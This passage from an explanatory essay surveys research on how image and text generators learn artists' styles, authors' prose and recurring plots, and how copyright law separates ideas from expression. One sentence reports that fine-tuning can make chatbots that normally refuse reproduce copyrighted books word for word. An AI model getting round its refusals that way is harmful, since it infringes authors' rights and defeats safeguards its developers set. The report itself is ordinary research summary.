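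Somepalli and colleagues then trained a network, the Contrastive Style Descriptor (CSD), to turn an image into a list of numbers that represents its style. The training data were 511,921 images from the web whose captions mentioned at least one of 3,840 artists, movements or media. Training made the lists more alike for images that shared a label and less alike for the rest. It also made them more alike for altered copies of the same image. Somepalli and colleagues made these copies only by flipping, rotating and resizing, because those changes leave the style intact. Networks that recognize objects often train on blurred and recoloured copies, which teaches them to ignore blur and colour. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

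In a collection of paintings by 1,119 artists, the painting that CSD rated closest to a given one was by the same artist 64.6 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. When CSD was wrong, it tended to pick an artist from the same movement, confusing Monet with his fellow Impressionists Sisley and Loiseau, and Picasso with Braque. Thirty untrained volunteers who tried to match works by the same artist were less accurate than every network in the comparison except one.

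The researchers averaged the lists for each artist's paintings into a single point, similar to a prototype in psychology. To score imitations, they compared this point with images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated when prompted with the artist's name. Georges Seurat scored high. Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator whose style an earlier version imitated well, scored low. The researchers later found a report that the developers had left his work out of the new version's training data. The comparison between versions resembles a test of removing a whole artist from the training data, but the two versions also use different components to interpret the prompt, so the missing pictures may not be the only cause of the low score.

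The findings about prompts are less clear. When the prompt was just "A painting in the style of" and a name, the closest training image carried that artist's label 24.5 percent of the time. The figure was 5.7 percent for prompts written by users and 4.9 percent when the prompt asked for a dog. In their analysis, Somepalli and colleagues report that users' prompts led to noticeable copying mainly when they were short and mentioned things the artist typically painted. In their conclusion, they say the opposite, that more complex prompts lead to more copying. The figures fit the analysis better, but the comparison is rough because users' prompts often contained several style labels.

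The dog pictures also test how well a model separates style from subject. Among artists the model imitated well, the more alike an artist's paintings were, the further the style score fell for dogs (a correlation of 0.57). It fell a lot for Fra Angelico, who painted mainly religious scenes, and less for Picasso, who painted a wide range of subjects. Prompts that named two artists and no subject mostly produced pictures of women, a common subject for those artists. The model had therefore learned to associate an artist's name with some of the artist's usual content as well as the style.

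Somepalli and colleagues warn that their definition of style rests strictly on artist attribution and is "certainly not a golden truth". They chose it because it let them build a dataset. A network that learns from artists' names can use anything that helps identify the artist, including subjects the artist often painted, such as haystacks.

### Trouble with style scores

Other researchers soon began to treat CSD scores as absolute grades for imitation. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked whether this is safe, using 1,799 works by 91 artists. He calculated for each artist

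*gap = median similarity among the artist's own works − highest median similarity to another artist's works*

Delacroix's works had a median similarity of 0.372 to one another and 0.455 to Goya's, a gap of −0.083. By this measure, a genuine Delacroix typically resembles a Goya more than another Delacroix. The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists, and in every case the most similar other artist came from a related tradition. Most of these 23 artists had few works in the collection, and when Frochte repeatedly resampled the works, only the gaps for Delacroix and the Japanese painter Kyōsai stayed clearly below zero. Averaging over all of an artist's works, as evaluators usually do, reduced the number of negative gaps to 15. A correction for images that are similar to almost every other image reduced it to 4. Three other widely used image networks had the same difficulty with artists who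 share a tradition.

Some newer evaluations divide style into parts. In *Salvation Lies Within* (2026), a model that reads images and text grades imitations from 0 to 10 for brushstroke, texture, colour and shape, and is instructed to ignore the subject. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026) compares five measures and concludes that style is not a single quantity, because an imitation can match a work's texture without matching its composition. It also reports that the average distance between works and their imitations was 11 times larger on one measure than on another, but this is weak evidence because each measure has its own scale.

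### How many pictures imitation takes

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the "imitation threshold", the number of training images of an artist's work at which a model begins to imitate it. Ideally, they would have trained many copies of a model, each with a different number of the artist's pictures, but they estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single artist. They instead compared different artists within one trained model.

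One study drew up two lists of 400 art styles each, one classical and one modern. For each name on the lists, it found the training images whose captions mentioned the name and used CSD to discard those that didn't look like the artist's work. For each style, it then generated 1,000 pictures using five different prompts and calculated their average CSD similarity to the training images. It sorted the names by number of training images and used a standard algorithm to find the first point where the similarity jumped.

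| Stable Diffusion version | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 images | 198 images |
| 2.1 | 185 images | 241 images |

The range of 200 to 600 images in the paper's abstract also covers the faces of celebrities and politicians, which had higher thresholds. An art expert rated generated pictures for 20 styles, and these ratings agreed with the threshold 95 percent of the time. Some apparent exceptions were counting errors. For example, the model imitated Gustav Adolf Mossa well, and although only 19 images matched his full name, another 15,850 appeared under "Mossa".

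The method assumes that the model would imitate an obscure artist as well as a famous one if it had trained on equally many images of their work, which is doubtful because artists often become famous for an unusually distinctive style. The number of images also differs from the number of works. Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 images for Van Gogh, who made only around 2,000 works, so the model must have trained on many of the works repeatedly. And since CSD confuses artists from the same school, a little-known Impressionist might score well because the model had learned from Monet. The thresholds are reasonable estimates for these three models, but they don't guarantee that an artist with 50 pictures online is safe from imitation.

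Far fewer pictures are enough when training concentrates on one artist. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a generator on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out art. They checked 10,000 of the remaining images by hand and found no paintings, though about 70 showed other art or design, such as sculptures and logos. For each of 17 artists, they then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 9 to 50 paintings. Each painting's caption described its content and ended with a phrase that stood for the style. The model could already draw much of the content, so the phrase came to represent how the artist painted it. A second loss term kept the generator's output unchanged when the phrase was absent.

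In a study with 42 participants, 76.2 percent preferred the adapter's pictures to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the artist's name. But the adapter won only 31.5 percent of comparisons with a style-transfer method that used Stable Diffusion, so earlier training on art still helps. Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images contributed most to particular pictures. For an imitation of Picasso, the top five images were all paintings by him, while photographs came first for imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein.

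This experiment is the clearest evidence that a personal style can depend on one person's works, because the generator had practically no other source for it. It is also good evidence of abstraction, because participants saw the style in scenes that the 20 or so paintings didn't contain, so the adapter had to retain something more general than the paintings.

### The person or the school

Van Gogh's swirls are distinctive, but many painters used bright, unmixed colours. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested how many artists have a style that distinguishes them from other artists. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists and trained a classifier to name the artist. It correctly named the artist for 72.8 percent of the paintings it had not trained on. For 89.3 percent of artists,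 it identified at least half of their paintings correctly. Palma il Giovane fell below that threshold because his work differs little from that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

The researchers also wanted signatures that a judge or an artist could understand, so they had a program label paintings using 260 descriptive terms. About 40 percent of artists used simple colours, but only 15 percent combined them with an Impressionist style, and longer combinations were rarer still. Matching the rarest combinations identified the right artist 61.6 percent of the time. One combination found only in Loiseau's work was landscape, simple colours and an impressionistic manner. That sounds more like a description of Impressionism than of Loiseau, and it may be unique to him more because of the labelling than because of his art. When people checked the labels, all three reviewers gave the same answer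 only 51 percent of the time. The classifier's result is stronger evidence that personal signatures exist, though the classifier may also have relied partly on subject matter.

Moayeri and colleagues then gave three image generators the titles of real paintings together with the artists' names. On average, the classifier recognized the intended artist in only 20.2 percent of cases. For sixteen artists, however, it classified at least three-quarters of the generated pictures correctly. These artists included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as the living artists Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka. Given prompts for 1,500 of Van Gogh's works, the generators rarely produced a near-duplicate but consistently reproduced elements of his style. For many of the other artists, they may have reproduced the conventions of a school instead of the artist's own style. These are early generators, and newer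 ones may imitate more artists.

### Measuring an author's prose

Code length can directly measure style in writing. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model on the works of each of eight authors and tested the models on held-out passages. The model trained on a passage's author always predicted that passage best, and so needed the fewest bits to encode it. The method also attributed the disputed fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson instead of L. Frank Baum, in line with earlier studies.

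Recurring characters and places could account for some of the saving in bits. But models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", also learned patterns specific to each author, though they were less accurate than models trained on full texts. Part of an author's style therefore consists of habits that few readers would notice or could describe.

Such habits are hard to convey in a prompt. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well six language models could imitate 400 ordinary people who had written news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, then wrote its own version of that text. The researchers checked the imitations with a program trained to decide whether two texts have the same author, which was right 88 to 91 percent of the time on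 texts by people. The table shows how often the program accepted an imitation as the person's own work. Each range covers the models tested, and only four of the six were tested without samples.

| Kind of text | With five samples (percent) | With no samples (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95 to 97 | 93 to 94 |
| Email | 96 to 97 | 85 to 86 |
| Forum posts | 50 to 66 | 49 to 57 |
| Blogs | 17 to 21 | 8 to 10 |

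The high scores for news are poor evidence of imitation, because models did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. The program was probably responding to the topic and format. In blogs, where personal style varies more, it rejected about four imitations in five.

Wang and colleagues got a much better result on the blogs with a different test. They built a profile of each author from features software can count, such as types of words and sentence patterns. With five samples, the imitations were closer to the intended author's profile than to other authors' about 83 percent of the time, roughly the same as for the bloggers' real posts. The models had apparently picked up the features on the list and missed others that the authorship program had learned from examples. Some of what the program detected may have been signs of machine writing. Increasing the number of samples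 from two to ten made little difference. The study used no human judges, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

### Readers compare imitations of famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) based their study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, on human judgments. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave three chatbots from 2024 the same instructions, which consisted of 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

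The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors. They cut the books into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. Each model then learned to write the original excerpt from its description. Because the description supplied the content, training focused on how the author would put it into words. The training data excluded the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

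The same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages without knowing which one a machine had written. For judgments of style, they also saw the author's original passage. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage:

| Readers and question | Prompted AI (percent) | Fine-tuned AI (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
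| Trained writers: better written | 27 | 58 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51 | 80 |
| General readers: better written | 57 | 70 |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. For style, the trained writers' ratio rose from 0.16 for prompted AI to 8.16 for fine-tuned AI. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, this squares the ordinary odds, so a ratio of 8.16 does not mean that the writers chose the fine-tuned passage eight times as often. A 74 percent chance corresponds to odds of 2.85 to 1, the square of which is about 8. The table's percentages for prompted AI come from reversing this calculation.

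Even so, the change is large, and readers preferred the AI's version of the style for 29 of the 30 authors. The amount of text available for fine-tuning made no clear difference. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the AI passages and the authors' own, so copying is an unlikely explanation. But each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage. The comparison was also uneven because the models had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers' instructions included 20 excerpts.

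It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning the author's style. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to reject passages that the program rated as more likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés explained about 16 percent of this effect. After fine-tuning, it explained almost none. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have removed some of the chatbot's own style, which would make a passage sound more like almost any good novelist.

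Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text it memorized earlier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that chatbots that normally refuse to reproduce copyrighted books can do so word for word after fine-tuning on an author's books. A model that imitates an author well in new passages may still contain passages memorized from that author's books.

### A summary of many works or a record of one person

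There is a good case that style is learned. Nobody could match any part of the harbour picture to a particular Van Gogh canvas. The model had to learn what hundreds of paintings have in common and leave out the cypresses, chairs and sunflowers that differ between them. A prototype does the same, and CSD represents an artist as an average. Models trained on one author also predict that author's unseen pages better than other models do, so they have learned a regularity that extends beyond their training pages. Much of what people call an artist's style belongs to a school, and a model can learn it from dozens of painters.

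One argument that a model retains an artist's style is that the style came from the artist's own decisions. Van Gogh decided that a night sky should swirl, though no rule of painting implies it, and he made similar decisions in one canvas after another. His style is like a birth date in that it can't be derived from a general rule, but it is much richer because it combines many decisions about line, colour and paint. On this view, a model that has condensed those decisions into a form it can apply to any subject has kept what was most personal in his work, even if it has lost every individual painting.

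These positions are compatible once we specify how much training data is removed. Removing any one painting hardly affects a model's ability to imitate the painter's style, but removing all of the painter's work can affect it greatly. Measuring memorization in bits involves the same choice, because the result depends on what the reference model was trained on. A model that can imitate Van Gogh holds a lot of extra information compared with a reference model that never trained on his paintings, but perhaps almost none compared with one that did.

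How much a style depends on one painter also varies. The argument for retention is strong for Van Gogh and for the artists in the adapter experiment, but much weaker for someone like Palma il Giovane. A model that had never trained on his paintings could probably produce a convincing imitation if it had learned only that he was an Italian Renaissance painter.

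## Stories that reuse the same plots, turns and names

A plot can belong to a whole tradition or to one person. In 1928 the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp published a study of about 100 Russian folktales. Their characters and settings differ, but Propp described them all using 31 kinds of event, which he called narrative functions. These functions tend to occur in a fixed order, and they include something the hero is forbidden to do, a villain's crime, a helper's gift, a struggle and a wedding. A plot schema is a sequence of such events general enough to fit many stories. A trope is a smaller convention, such as the long-lost father.

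In *Cinderella*, a stepmother keeps the heroine from a ball, a fairy godmother gives her a dress and a carriage, and a prince identifies her by her slipper and marries her. Suppose a chatbot writes about an engineer whose manager bars her from a conference. A retired colleague lends her a pass, and an investor hears her speak, traces her through a notebook she left behind, and funds her company. Both stories have a ban, a gift, a recognition and a reward in the same order, but they share almost no words.

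Reusing a schema does not show that a model has memorized anything, because human writers do it too. Shakespeare took the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from an English poem that was itself a retelling. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted Propp's list for Chinese web novels and found that each of six common types of scene followed its usual pattern at least 60 percent of the time. A battle, for example, usually goes from an opening situation to a struggle and then to victory or defeat. Researchers therefore need to find out whether models repeat themselves more than people do, and what they repeat.

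### Counting echoes

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, had GPT-4 continue a very short story by Franz Kafka 100 times, from the point where a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled this. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery. Each ending seems reasonable on its own, and the repetition is obvious only when a reader sees many together.

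To measure such repetition, the researchers divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. To score a segment, they cut the story off at each earlier point and have a model continue it 20 times from there. GPT-4 then checks whether something similar to the segment's plot happens in each continuation, ignoring names and small details. The score is

*score = Σ<sub>j</sub> 0.9<sup>j</sup> × (−ln p<sub>j</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> 0.9<sup>j</sup>*

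where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of continuations that contain the event when the model has seen the first *j* segments. A high score means that the event rarely recurs. Early cut-off points count more, because an event that recurs when the model has seen little of the story is especially predictable.

Suppose the heroine finds a hidden letter in the fourth segment. A similar discovery occurs in 2 of 20 continuations from the first segment, 5 of 20 from the second and 10 of 20 from the third. The values of −ln *p* are 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69, and the weights are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The score is their weighted average, (2.07 + 1.12 + 0.51) ÷ 2.44 = 1.52. If only one of the 20 continuations from each segment had included the discovery, the score would be 3.00.

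An event that never recurs would have no finite score, because the formula would take the logarithm of zero. One human-written story in the paper begins with a note under the door that reads "DUCK!" and ends with a neighbour holding up another that reads "Goose." Its segments score either 3.00 or 13.82. The higher number is minus the natural logarithm of one in a million, so the program seems to replace zero with one in a million. If so, an event that never recurs scores almost 11 points more than one that recurs once in 20 continuations, and a story's average depends mainly on how many of its events the model never produced.

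The study covered 50 stories from a Reddit forum for amateur writers and 50 plot summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote from the same openings. The human stories scored much higher than the models' stories. Llama 3's stories scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 supplied the continuations, while the human stories scored more than 6 points higher than Llama 3's. The two models therefore repeat many of the same events, although different companies trained them.

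This is good evidence that models repeat themselves and each other, but weaker evidence that people don't. The score depends on what a model would write, so a twist that thousands of amateur writers use would still score high if models rarely used it.

### Comparing stories with one another

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) avoided this problem by comparing human stories with other human stories. They collected two human stories for each of 44 Reddit prompts. Each pair was posted within 15 minutes, so the second writer had little chance to borrow from the first. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also wrote two stories for each prompt. A judge then read one story and chose which of two others had a narrative more similar to it.

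People judged 100 of these sets, and the two judges of each set agreed 86 percent of the time. When the first story came from a model and the choice was between a human story and one by a different model, the judges chose the other model's story 91 percent of the time, though there were only 28 such sets. For a larger comparison of 53,240 sets, GPT-5 extracted each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and a program measured how similar they were. Its results matched the human judges' choices 82 percent of the time.

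When a comparison included another story by the same model, the program matched the two 80 to 90 percent of the time for most of the larger models. It matched a human story with another person's 30.8 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if human stories were no closer to each other than to the models' stories. A human story was therefore usually more like a model's story than like another person's.

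Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as convergence on a "mean" narrative. If four people stand at the corners of a square, someone in the middle is closer to each of them than they are to one another, and a prototype is related to the members of its category in the same way. The pattern was clearest for the four largest models. In the comparisons where an AI judge was most confident, it matched a human story with another human story, rather than with one from these models, only 6.8 percent of the time. When the alternative came from a much smaller OLMo model, the figure was 50 percent, because the small models' stories were unlike human ones in general.

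The usual remedies did little to make the stories more varied. The researchers gave each model all the earlier stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike but remained far closer to other models' stories than to human ones. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely, clearly helped only the version of OLMo from before preference training, in which a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better.

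Ma and colleagues also found repetition in the order of events. They had three models continue the same passages five times each and labelled Propp's narrative functions in the results. Three of the five continuations by Doubao, a Chinese model, had the same sequence of seven functions, and the other two differed from it in only one. Ma and colleagues conclude that models repeat templates because they don't understand narrative functions. The evidence for this is thin, because no human writers continued the same passages for comparison and the test of understanding used just two short texts. The best models labelled only 36 percent of the functions correctly, but many novelists who use these functions well could not label them either.

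### One book's events and characters

A model can also reuse the plot of a particular book, rather than a schema found in thousands of stories. Copyright law makes a similar distinction, since anyone may use a stock scene. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 118 copyrighted novels. The researchers had GPT-4 list about 20 important events from a study guide's summary of each novel. They then gave a model the opening of a story based on one of these events and asked it to write an original story.

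Another program checked which events on the list appeared in the result. A simple search counted the novel's characters, leaving out any named in the prompt. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it named more than three. A separate test on 16 novels measured how often a model could continue a passage almost word for word. The table shows the percentage of outputs that counted as copying:

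| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| The 70-billion model with exact phrases blocked | 0.6 | 7.2 | 15.5 |
| The 70-billion model after post-training | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The larger model copied more near-exact text, events and characters. Blocking phrases that occur in the books almost eliminated near-exact text but had little effect on events and characters, so the model could reproduce parts of a novel's plot without its wording. Post-training reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3, but in one version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, copying of events rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent after post-training.

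The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The figures for events are uncertain. People who checked the program's work found that about a third of the events it reported were not in the story. Chen and colleagues also did not test novels that the models had never encountered, which would have shown how many events match by chance. The character names are better evidence, because the search for them was more accurate and a model is unlikely to produce four names from the same novel by chance. However, the model may have learned the names and events from reviews, summaries or fan fiction rather than the novel itself.

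### Elias and the lighthouse

Models also repeat some words and names that belong to neither a common schema nor the plot of one book. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using five versions of the request "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one word from a set of 11. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias.

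To find the source, they compared these stories with 2,700 recent novels and with the training data of OLMo 3. The table gives the number of occurrences per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Recent novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

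The words are most common in post-training data, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. The share of stories with one of these words rose from 3.0 percent in the first stage of post-training, where OLMo imitates sample answers, to 8.0 percent in the preference stage and 10.9 percent in a final stage of training by reward. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training favours lighthouse stories because they contain no copyrighted characters or adult material.

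The theory of preference training explains how a mild preference could have such a large effect. In theory, the best solution to the training task is

*new probability of a story ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)*

where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In an invented example, a model is equally likely to write any of 100 stories, and raters prefer the lighthouse story to each of the others 62 percent of the time. In the usual conversion, this corresponds to a reward 0.5 higher. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the story's weight grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. Its probability rises from 1 percent to 148 ÷ (148 + 99), or 60 percent. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows that a model can write a story most of the time even if raters only slightly prefer it.

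Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories, so they have not shown that these stories cause the repetition. The training data of the other three models are not public. All four models often wrote about lighthouses, but their most common character names differed. Elias was the most common in Google's model, Mara in OpenAI's and Elara in OLMo.

Comparisons of base and post-trained models give more direct evidence that post-training narrows the range of stories. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tested five pairs of small base and post-trained models on 53 Reddit prompts. Each model wrote 50 stories per prompt, starting from the first few words of 50 human stories. In every pair, the post-trained model's stories were less varied in wording and meaning. They were more likely to fall within the range of human stories but covered less of it. In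 the OLMo models, for which every stage of training is available, preference training caused most of the loss.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a larger OLMo model through the same stages. They cut off stories at several points and compared the model's continuations with the original text. One measure was how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next. Human writers dwell on one subject and then change abruptly, so these distances vary a lot. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the variation was 8 percent below the human level for the base model, 15 percent below after the first stage of post-training, and about 22 percent below by the end. The base model received only the story, while the later versions also received an instruction, so the drop between the base model and the first post-trained version may be partly due to the prompt. The base model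 already showed less variation than human writers, so post-training isn't the only source of the difference.

### Memorized, average or unused

These three kinds of repetition can look alike in a finished story, but they probably depend on different parts of the training data:

| What recurs | Example | What developers would probably have to remove to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A common schema | a helper's gift lets the hero succeed | a large share of all stories |
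| One book's plot | several events and names from *Harry Potter* | the book, its summaries and its fan fiction |
| A post-training habit | Elias the lighthouse keeper | possibly a few thousand post-training stories |

A common schema is an abstraction by most of the usual tests, because it works with new characters and settings and no single story is necessary for learning it. A model learns the schema from its training data, but Propp also learned his functions by reading folktales, and nobody would say that he had merely memorized the tales. Reusing one novel's events and names is much closer to memorization, because the content comes from one work even if the wording doesn't. A model can similarly memorize a birth date without memorizing the sentence that gave it.

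Another possibility is that models repeat themselves because they have correctly estimated what the average story is like. The finding that human stories resemble models' stories more than they resemble other human stories supports this. However, an accurate picture of human fiction would include its variety. If the most common ending to human stories about a lost dog is that the owner finds it, and 30 percent end that way, a model that matched human writing would use that ending 30 percent of the time. A model that always used it would have identified the most common ending but would misrepresent how people write.

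The names that models reuse are mostly not the most common human ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, analysed 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. When free to choose names, a typical model gave more than a fifth of its named characters the same one. The five most common names in the stories overlapped with the five most common in birth records only in French, where Leo came first in both. But 16.6 percent of the models' French characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7 percent of babies. Models' plots may therefore be close to the human average even when details such as names are far from it.

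A third explanation is that models have learned a wide range of stories but use only a small part of it. Names are the best evidence for this. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most-used names, it began to overuse others. Gemma, a Google model, named 44 characters Hemlock. The share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52 to 20 percent, so many of the replacements were invented. This suggests that the problem is less the particular names than how a model chooses among them.

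In another method, which worked much better, the model wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names and gave each set a probability. A program picked one set at random according to these probabilities. The chance that two characters from different parts of the collection had the same name fell by an average of 89 percent, and 43 percent of the English names were still real ones. Filling the blanks with a single set of names did not solve the problem, so asking for several sets seems to have made the difference. The models could evidently produce many more suitable names than they normally did.

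For plots, the evidence that models have learned more than they produce is promising but less direct. Peeperkorn and colleagues increased variety without lowering quality by using a base model's predictions to guide its post-trained version. This shows that the base model had learned a wider range of stories in pretraining, but the post-trained model might no longer be able to produce them by itself. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) reports that further training on artificial examples made the stories of an 8-billion-parameter model more varied, so the loss of variety is at least partly reversible. But varied output is not always evidence of learning, since random text is varied too. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out the base version of their small OLMo model because it did not write coherent stories.

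Xu and colleagues tried to get more unusual plots from GPT-4 by generating 100 versions of each story segment and keeping the one with the highest score. The finished story scored as high as a human one when they checked each segment against 20 continuations per cut-off point. When they used 100, it scored 6.4 points lower than the human story for the same prompt. This was only one story, but it suggests that GPT-4 would produce its less common plot turns again, while it would not produce many of the human writer's.

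## A chatbot's summary of A Game of Thrones: copyright's levels of abstraction

Anyone may write a story in which a helper's gift saves the hero, but a writer who retells a recent novel scene by scene can infringe its copyright even if every sentence is new. Judges therefore had to separate the general from the particular in stories long before researchers tried to in neural networks. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York applied those judges' methods to ChatGPT's summary of George R.R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones*.

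Copyright protects how a work expresses an idea, fact or method, but not the idea, fact or method itself. Lawyers call this the idea-expression distinction. In the United States, it rests on section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which excludes ideas, procedures, concepts, principles and discoveries from protection, whatever form they take in a work. Anyone may write about noble families fighting over a throne, but reprinting Martin's novel requires permission. Most disputes fall between these two clear cases.

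### Learned Hand's series of abstractions

The best-known way of thinking about the middle ground comes from *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, a 1930 decision by the appeals judge Learned Hand. Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a hit play about a Jewish man and an Irish Catholic woman who marry against their fathers' wishes. The fathers make peace after grandchildren are born. Nichols sued Universal over its film *The Cohens and the Kellys*, which also had a secret marriage between the children of a Jewish and an Irish family, quarrelling fathers, a grandchild and a reconciliation.

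Hand reasoned that copyright must cover more than a play's exact words, because a plagiarist could otherwise escape by changing a few of them. But a play can also be described in a series of ways that leave out more and more of what happens, until all that remains may be a single sentence about its subject. Protection has to end somewhere in this series, or a playwright could own an idea. Hand wrote of that point: "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can."

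Religion drives the fathers' quarrel in the play but has no role in the film, where an inheritance matters more. The two works share little beyond feuding fathers, a marriage between their children and a reconciliation, which is the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* with a happier ending. Hand held that Nichols could not own so general a plot even if she had invented it. He took the same view of characters. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a close imitation of Sir Toby Belch might infringe it, but any playwright could still write a drunken knight.

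### Filtering out what nobody owns

A work usually mixes protected and unprotected material at every level of Hand's series. Hand's old court, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, set out a procedure for separating the two in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). The software company Altai had sold a program that contained code copied from a competitor. When its managers found out, they assigned programmers who had not seen the copied code to rewrite those parts. The competitor argued that the new version still copied its program's structure.

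Under the court's procedure, a judge first describes the program at each level of abstraction, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose. The judge then filters out the unprotected material at every level and compares only what is left with the other program. Very little was left in this case. For example, the court filtered out the list of services the program needed, because that list followed from the other software the program had to work with. The court therefore ruled that the rewritten version did not infringe.

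Filtration removes facts, anything already in the public domain, and expression that has merged with its idea. Expression merges with an idea when the idea can be stated in only a few ways, so that owning one of them comes close to owning the idea. For this reason, another appeals court refused in 1967 to protect a sales contest rule that told entrants to put their name, address and Social Security number on a form.

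Copyright also doesn't protect stock scenes, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. These include the incidents, characters and settings that a subject practically requires. In 1980 the Second Circuit considered a film about the airship *Hindenburg* that, like an earlier book on the disaster, showed the crew drinking in a German beer hall. The court held that nobody can own such a scene, because it is hard to write about a historical period without the standard devices.

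As Haviv and colleagues explain, courts filter a work according to conditions at the time of the alleged infringement. An original device can lose protection by becoming standard in its genre, while a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it. The more protected expression remains after filtering, the further protection reaches. A news article that mainly reports facts has "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copying. A novel with developed characters and an intricate plot has "thick" protection, which can extend to a version written in entirely different words.

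### A ladder for a novel

Hand's series is continuous, but it is easier to use with a few fixed levels, so the table applies six to *A Game of Thrones*. The third column gives the usual position in American law, though the outcome of a real case depends on how much of the material someone takes.

| Level | Example | Does copyright protect it? | What a model may retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | a page of the novel | yes | a passage it can recite |
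| Paraphrase | the same page, reworded sentence by sentence | usually | the content of a passage without its wording |
| Detailed events | Bran discovers the queen's affair with her brother, then falls from a tower | often, in combination | named characters and what happens to them |
| Outline | a lord goes to court, uncovers a secret and dies for it | rarely | a plot schema |
| Genre | medieval fantasy with rival noble houses | no | conventions shared by thousands of books |
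| Theme | honour is dangerous in politics | no | an idea found in every kind of text |

A model can hold a book at one level of abstraction without holding it at every level below. In the COPYBENCH experiments, models copied events without the wording, and models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies recited the wording without being able to use the facts. The levels describe patterns that fit a text, and several can fit the same output, so they don't show how a network stores information.

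### What ChatGPT wrote

Martin, David Baldacci and other authors are suing OpenAI over the training of its models and the text ChatGPT produces. OpenAI asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to dismiss the claim about ChatGPT's outputs. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's account of the ruling, *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the complaint included no examples of these outputs and that the outputs were like summaries of news articles, which Stein had found lawful a few months earlier. The authors had since submitted examples, and Stein decided to consider them.

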